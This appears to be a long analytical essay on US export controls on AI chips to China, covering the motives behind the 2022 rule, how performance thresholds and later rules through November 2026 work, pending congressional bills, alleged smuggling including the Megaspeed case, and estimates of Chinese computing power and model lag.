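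The evidence of existential worry would be stronger if the same officials had taken steps that only a fear of losing control of AI could explain. The rule put no limits on American laboratories, and Biden's executive order on AI safety came a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a history based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, finds that AI safety entered the effort to agree on guardrails with China only late in his term. Officials could still have held the view, which Aschenbrenner later made famous, that a longer American lead would allow more time to make AI safe. Someone who believed that might well start by restricting China. But Transformer, which argues that AGI was part of the motive, doesn't quote anyone in the government saying so in 2022.

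Some people who worried about extinction also seem to have been unsure what to think of the controls. A week after the announcement, a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, listed open questions about the controls for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and overlaps heavily with longtermism. The rest of the post's title is a question about the effects on existential risk. That doesn't look like a movement carrying out an agreed plan, although officials with such a plan probably wouldn't have announced it on a forum.

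### Older reasons for restricting China

Washington had been tightening its technology policy towards China for years. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress then banned federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two telecommunications companies that American officials suspected of ties to China's military.

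In 2019 the Trump administration also stopped American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. This did less damage than officials had expected, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. So in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. This let it stop TSMC in Taiwan from making chips for Huawei. McGuire told The Wire China that his colleagues had seen a "chokepoint" in the chip supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. Biden's team applied the same tool to AI chips. The fight over Huawei was mainly about telephone networks and spying, so fear of superintelligence can't explain where the tool came from.

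In an Oxford master's thesis, Kot looks further back. Since the 1990s, the United States had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. Kot argues that telling them apart became harder as Chinese companies grew more subordinate to the state and as civilian and military industry became more integrated, which Xi has encouraged under a policy called military-civil fusion. For example, a Chinese cloud company might order a thousand advanced chips for online shopping, but the army could ask to use them the next year, and Washington would have no reliable way to find out. If officials can't tell which buyers are safe, the cautious choice is to refuse to export the chips to China at all.

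The text of the rule supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that military-civil fusion had weakened its existing controls by making forbidden uses harder to recognise. Kot acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case and may draw too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. The argument also explains why the ban covered the whole country better than it explains the choice of AI chips, since suspicion of military-civil fusion could have justified banning many other goods with military uses. Somebody still had to decide that these chips were worth a confrontation, which probably required believing that AI would be very powerful.

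Economic rivalry made the controls easier for both parties to accept. Phenomenal World describes Biden as completing the economic nationalism that Trump had begun, and points to the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking. The Wire China reports that Biden asked for narrow controls but told his team to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China in general. But commercial advantage can't be the whole explanation. China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and a government that cared only about American sales would probably not have banned sales of the company's best products there.

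The timing can also be explained without alarm about AGI. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking equipment, were going slowly. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then in August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the sea around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction had created an "enabling environment" for the controls.

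Public alarm about extinction can't have caused the 2022 controls, because the best-known warnings came in 2023. Private alarm is harder to rule out, since Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute.

### Did AGI matter more later?

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls in October 2023, it gave AI a larger role in its justification. It warned that advanced AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also said China wanted to use such models to surpass the military power of the United States and its allies. The danger it described was still that China's military would become stronger.

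Transformer reports that Biden's officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. In 2022, Sullivan treated AI as one important technology among several, but in 2025 he told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender". Officials looking back from 2025 may also remember their early decisions as more far-sighted about AI than they were.

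In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued a much broader rule that limited AI chips for most of the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an attempt to decide how widely America should share its AI technology. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. Fear of Chinese weapons laboratories alone does not easily explain such a rule. It makes more sense if officials thought that the countries with the largest data centres would have a lasting advantage, so AGI had probably become a stronger motive by then. The 2022 controls were less like this rule than Transformer suggests. It states that they also covered model weights, but the Commerce Department's own list of what it changed that October includes no such measure.

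The rule of November 2026 shows that a government's wording can be a poor guide to its motives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", but the rule's stated aim is to stop buyers from getting round existing controls by using data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that BIS cited the risk of diversion when it extended licensing to five more countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the rule was the government's first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Since officials used the term "super intelligence" without giving runaway AI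 as a reason, those who wrote the 2022 controls might have worried about AGI without mentioning it.

We can therefore be very confident that the 2022 controls were mainly a response to rivalry with China. Sullivan, Biden and the departments that agreed to the policy had enough military and economic reasons to act without any concern about extinction. It is less certain, but still likely, that officials extended a plan for chipmaking equipment to AI chips because they believed AI would become powerful, and that much of this belief came from people from CSET and Schmidt's commission. Some of these specialists may also have feared losing control of AI. Matheny's earlier research makes this plausible in his case, but there is no public evidence that the fear was decisive. Without these specialists, Washington would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, but it might have taken longer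 to restrict Nvidia's chips.

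## How do the chip controls work, and how have they changed?

The United States has licensed exports of sensitive goods, such as machine tools and night-vision equipment, for decades, and it added AI chips to this system in October 2022. The Export Administration Regulations include the Commerce Control List, in which each entry describes a kind of product and has a code. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them are in 4A090. The exporting company itself decides which entry its product belongs to, checks the rules for the destination and applies to BIS for a licence if one is required. Anyone who deliberately ships without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

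A company that needs a licence may still get one, so BIS's policy on applications matters as much as the list. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless they have an exceptional reason to approve them. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its merits. The government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal without taking a chip off the list, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

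The policy also depends on the country. China, Russia and Iran are in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way as China.

The Entity List instead names companies, universities and laboratories that the government considers a threat. A supplier generally needs a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, including goods it could ship to other firms in the same country without one. Listed firms could get round the list by setting up new companies. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. Trump and Xi then agreed a trade truce, and *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) paused the extension from 10 November 2025. The pause was due to end in November 2026.

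Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to Shenzhen doesn't pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule, which the first Trump administration had used against Huawei, still puts it under American law. Under the version for AI chips, a chip made abroad is subject to US regulations if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on equipment derived from such technology. Nearly every factory that can make advanced chips uses American machines.

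This rule also covers chips designed by non-American companies. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI processor and asks TSMC to make it, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it. The US can't directly enforce the rule in Taiwan, but a manufacturer that ignored it could lose the American tools, software and spare parts it needs to operate.

### Scoring a chip

The regulations need a way to tell a powerful AI chip from an ordinary one. Since 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

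TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can do about 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,400.

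Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different kind of operation. For example, the H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each counts for half as much, so the score is the same. Sellers also can't lower the score by using a speed measured in practice, because the calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum.

TPP measures only how fast a chip calculates, not how fast it can fetch data from its memory or exchange data with other chips, both of which matter a lot for AI. For much of the controls' history, Nvidia has designed chips around whatever the current test measured, and BIS has then changed the test.

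### The chips that got through in 2022

The 2022 rule used an earlier version of the same score and set the threshold just below the score of Nvidia's A100, about 5,000. A chip needed a licence only if it met that threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Chips that train a large model together must keep sharing their results, which gave officials a reason to target those with fast connections.

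A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by designing chips that met just one. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later made a Chinese version of the H100 in the same way, the H800, which kept the full score of 15,800. Slower connections hamper training, but engineers can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips share less data.

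In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, dates the change to 17 November 2023 and describes it as a way to close loopholes.

A threshold based on TPP alone would have left another gap. Suppose a manufacturer cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip. Each piece would score about 3,950, below 4,800, and a buyer could put the four back together in one package. The new rule therefore added a second measure:

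performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. A quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the score and a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19. For sales to China, the two measures worked together like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
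| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could require a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could require a licence |

These terms applied to chips for data centres. BIS was more lenient with powerful chips for gaming computers.

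The manufacturer could still evade the rule by splitting the H100 into ten smaller chips, each with a TPP just under 1,600. But connecting ten small chips so that they work as well as one large one is difficult and expensive.

The H20 fits within the limits that remained. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. It uses the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the calculating circuitry switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or advance notice. It has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating, so the H20 was much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

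The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They now needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China too, wherever the chips were going.

### Memory and machines

A country that can't buy AI chips can try to make them, so the controls have also covered manufacturing since 2022. The first rule required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced logic chips (the kind that do the calculating) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. These numbers are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The rule also set similar limits for memory factories and stopped Americans from helping these plants without a licence.

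In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack these memory chips and place them beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. The new rule covered stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area, which included every kind of high-bandwidth memory then in production. Two of the three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so the new controls depended on the foreign direct product rule.

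But the memory rule did not cover stacks already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could still sell China an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of this memory, while a Chinese chip designer needed a licence to buy the same memory separately. The rule made more sense as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers than as a way to keep the memory out of China.

The same package added 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software to the controls and put 140 more names on the Entity List. It also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. A Chinese factory can therefore still get a machine that the US would refuse to license if the Japanese or Dutch government allows the sale.

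### The diffusion rule

Until January 2025 the controls mainly applied to China and countries from which chips might reach it. On 15 January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups.

Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely. License applications for China, Russia and other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count towards the limit, and large cloud companies could get more if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United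 States or partner countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

Exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the partner countries. 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed would take about a month to perform that many operations. The requirement did not apply to weights that a developer had already published, since anyone could download them, or to closed models weaker than the best published ones. If someone published a stronger model, more closed models could be exported without a licence.

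The rule never took practical effect. Most of its requirements were to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. According to Morrison Foerster, chip companies and friendly governments had protested the rule, and officials promised a replacement without settling what it would be. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters had to work out which parts still mattered.

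### The H20 ban and its reversal

The next change came in a letter to Nvidia rather than a public rule. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20's calculating speed was still below every threshold, but the letter applied to chips with its memory speed or connection speed, which TPP leaves out. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips it had already made or promised to buy.

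In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would approve the sales. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD, its main American rival, agreed to similar terms. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It is also hard to explain on security grounds, as an H20 is no less useful to the Chinese military when the US Treasury has taken a share of the price. (Nvidia's argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology is a different justification and doesn't need the payment.)

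BIS can send such a letter quickly, so a company has little chance to redesign its product before the letter arrives. But other exporters may not know about the letter, the public can't read the reasoning behind it, and an administration can reverse it just as quickly.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its score is more than six times the H20's, and its memory is faster than the H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, made this a regulation. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau.

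A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS limited memory speed as well as calculating speed because of its experience with the H20. The H200 qualifies on both measures, with a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, so it exceeds both limits and remains under a presumption of denial. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fall just inside the limits and have it qualify.

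The exporter has to meet several other conditions:

- It must show that there are enough of the chips for American buyers and that making more for China won't take factory capacity away from them.
- The computing power it sends to China, measured in TPP, can't exceed 50% of what it has sold of the same product to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips and confirm what they can do.
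- The Chinese buyer can't use them for military purposes and must have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using them remotely.

The volume limit could still allow large exports to China. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 300,000 to China. That is six times as many H100-class chips as the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country such as India. But the limit would stop growing once Americans had switched to Blackwell chips and stopped buying H200s.

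Testing the chips in the United States also gave the government a way to collect its money. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States and then to China, and in January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on them as they entered the United States. Because the tariff is on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least formally.

The condition about military use is the hardest to check, because tests in an American laboratory can measure a chip's speed accurately but can't show who will use it later. BIS had justified the original controls partly by arguing that it couldn't reliably separate civilian buyers in China from military ones, and a promise from the buyer doesn't solve that problem.

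### Chinese companies outside China

From 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to an office in another country. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule and BIS stopped enforcing it, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

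BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement had not lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that an exporter still needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A Chinese internet company therefore can't avoid the controls by having its Malaysian subsidiary order the chips. The guidance didn't formally change the rules, but a year of doubt may well have led some exporters to act as though the requirement had lapsed.

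The guidance applied to companies that buy chips but not to those that rent remote access to them. BIS has generally not treated such rentals as exports because only data crosses a border.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, deals with chip rental by regulating the chips before they reach the data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

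"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A data centre in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s would be below the threshold if it rented 500 of them to Chinese companies, and above it if it rented them 1,000. The operator couldn't stay below the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings and linking them to work as one, because linked data centres count together.

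The threshold is low compared with what training a leading model requires. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations in the diffusion rule's test. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could run finished models or do smaller experiments.

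The rule also covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips. If an operator imports chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change can require a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". US export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but an operator can't rely on this exemption if it knows the chips are for a restricted data centre.

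The rules make an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is probably true of an algorithm that picks videos, but the same processors can train a language model. An operator would therefore have to know what its customers are doing with the chips as well as who they are.

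The law firm Morrison Foerster also expects legal trouble over earlier data-centre deals that gave Chinese companies remote access. It says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about those deals. If BIS is right about the law, some of them may have needed licences that nobody sought.

Companies must also now get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so Microsoft, for example, can keep building in Malaysia while a local rival waits for US approval. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

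Since early 2025, a factory making an advanced chip for an outside designer has had to presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise in one of several approved ways. The new rule removes some of those ways for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach that the diffusion rule gave the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

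The rule uses the administration's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence" (SI), which comes from an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Its stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies, among others, to train "advanced SI models" on American "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". The threshold of 12 million TPP is far too low to single out a project to build machines smarter than people, so the rule isn't aimed at superintelligence in the older sense.

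According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is just as binding, but BIS officials will have to interpret and enforce a text they didn't draft. It is an interim rule, so BIS may revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

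### What Congress may add

All these rules rest on powers that Congress has given the executive branch, so one administration could ban the H20 and then allow the H200 within a year. Rules written into law would be harder to reverse. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

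The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). License applications for these chips already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate effect on trade might be small. But a president who wanted to approve sales, as Trump did with the H200, would have to wait for the ban to expire or get Congress to change the law.

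The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to send a chip a signal from a computer at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. An operator could use this to prove that a chip sold to Singapore wasn't in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

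The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as America does. This would address the weakness that the December 2024 exemption left.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to control the renting of computing power, not just the shipping of chips. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it wasn't among the three bills chosen in July for the defence bill. The November rule achieves part of the same aim by requiring licences for the chips. But it is weaker for chips that were already abroad, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

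*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that support for the chip measures then grew after revelations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. It adds that US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

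Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The same day, its chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for stronger chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed.

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Overwatch Act and now calls it "SI Overwatch", said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. The survey he was citing did find a majority on his side, but a smaller one. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57% favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The higher figure, 64%, was the share who wanted chip trade policy to make it a priority to stop China from gaining a military advantage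 in AI.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which contains three chip measures. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) confirms that the Overwatch Act is one of them. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. The measures will become law only if both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. A year earlier, congressional leaders dropped a different chip measure before that year's defence bill reached this stage. It would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips.

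| Date | Main test or change | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and connections of 600 GB/s | Presumption of denial |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Presumption of denial; advance notice for some weaker chips |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory above 2 GB/s per mm²; more equipment | Licence needed |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule: worldwide licences, country limits, model weights | Presumption of denial; rule abandoned in May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
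| April 2025 | Letter covering the H20 | Licence needed; sales allowed again from August |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, with a 50% volume limit |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Licence still needed |
| November 2026 | Data centres giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP; five more countries | Case-by-case review for the data centres |

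## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have almost certainly made the best chips harder for Chinese companies to get. Good chips still reach Chinese developers, which is partly why Washington keeps rewriting the rules, but the developers complain that they don't have enough. The controls have probably also left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, and slowed its best models by some months, though nobody knows how many. The effect on models is the hardest to establish because a company short of chips can rent them abroad, write more efficient software or learn from its rivals' models.

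### What Chinese companies can buy

Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, before the April 2025 ban on the chip. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid roughly $80,000 for the equivalent of one H100, which costs about $25,000 from the manufacturer. The H20's fast memory made up for the higher price when companies used it to run finished models, but the controls had roughly tripled the price of computing power for training.

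Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in mid-2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, the United States opened the way for sales of the stronger H200, but licences have not guaranteed supply. Tao's article in the state-run Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), describes a halt in shipments of that generation of chips and quotes an analyst who expects Chinese companies to revise their plans.

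Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI estimated how many chips they had brought into China by the end of 2025 in two ways:

- The researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted the total for false accusations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s.
- They multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

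Their combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the share of smuggling that is detected could be between 10% and 80%. At 1.6 million, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large is hard to dismiss, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

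### The Megaspeed case

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to American authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

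In November 2026 Bloomberg found filings from Chinese lenders that placed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Shipping those chips to China requires an American licence, so somebody probably broke the law, though the filings don't show that Megaspeed did. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that the firm that pledged one of the servers as loan collateral calls its ties to Megaspeed "ordinary commercial cooperation".

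The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips remains an allegation, and the company denies wrongdoing. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). American officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, but nobody has proved it.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after revelations about an affair with her raised security concerns (Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026)). Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. It said that, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, it was confident his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Huang (2026), in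 *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, so clearing the company would noticeably lower that total.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Chinese software is also less mature, which probably widens the gap in practice.

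Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI's researchers worked out Huawei's output by asking what memory each group of chips could use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

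About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and the researchers expect old stocks of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The December 2024 controls on memory may therefore only now be starting to take full effect.

Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting up to 384 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's system.

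Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China than Epoch AI is, and forecasts that Chinese processors and advanced memory will no longer depend on foreign suppliers by 2027 or 2028. It reports that Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But many of the chips sold in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the revenue overstates what Chinese factories could produce alone.

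### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 11%, largely because researchers count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI, from sales and company accounts |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI, from customs and production records |
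| Electricity that the chips can draw | About 11% | Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which finds that China's share has fallen over time. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips would raise that share to 8% or 9%, close to the figure from customs records. The estimate in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is higher partly because less efficient chips use more power for the same work.

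None of the three includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The companies may rely heavily on these chips, but there is no good estimate of how many they use. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule on renting will test that prediction.

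China's computing power is also spread across smaller sites, which makes it harder to train one very large model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

Money could explain some of the difference. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they couldn't have matched American spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any chip.

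### How far behind the models are

Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American models' scores on Epoch AI's index. That lag has varied widely, so a single Chinese release, whether impressive or disappointing, doesn't show whether the controls have worked.

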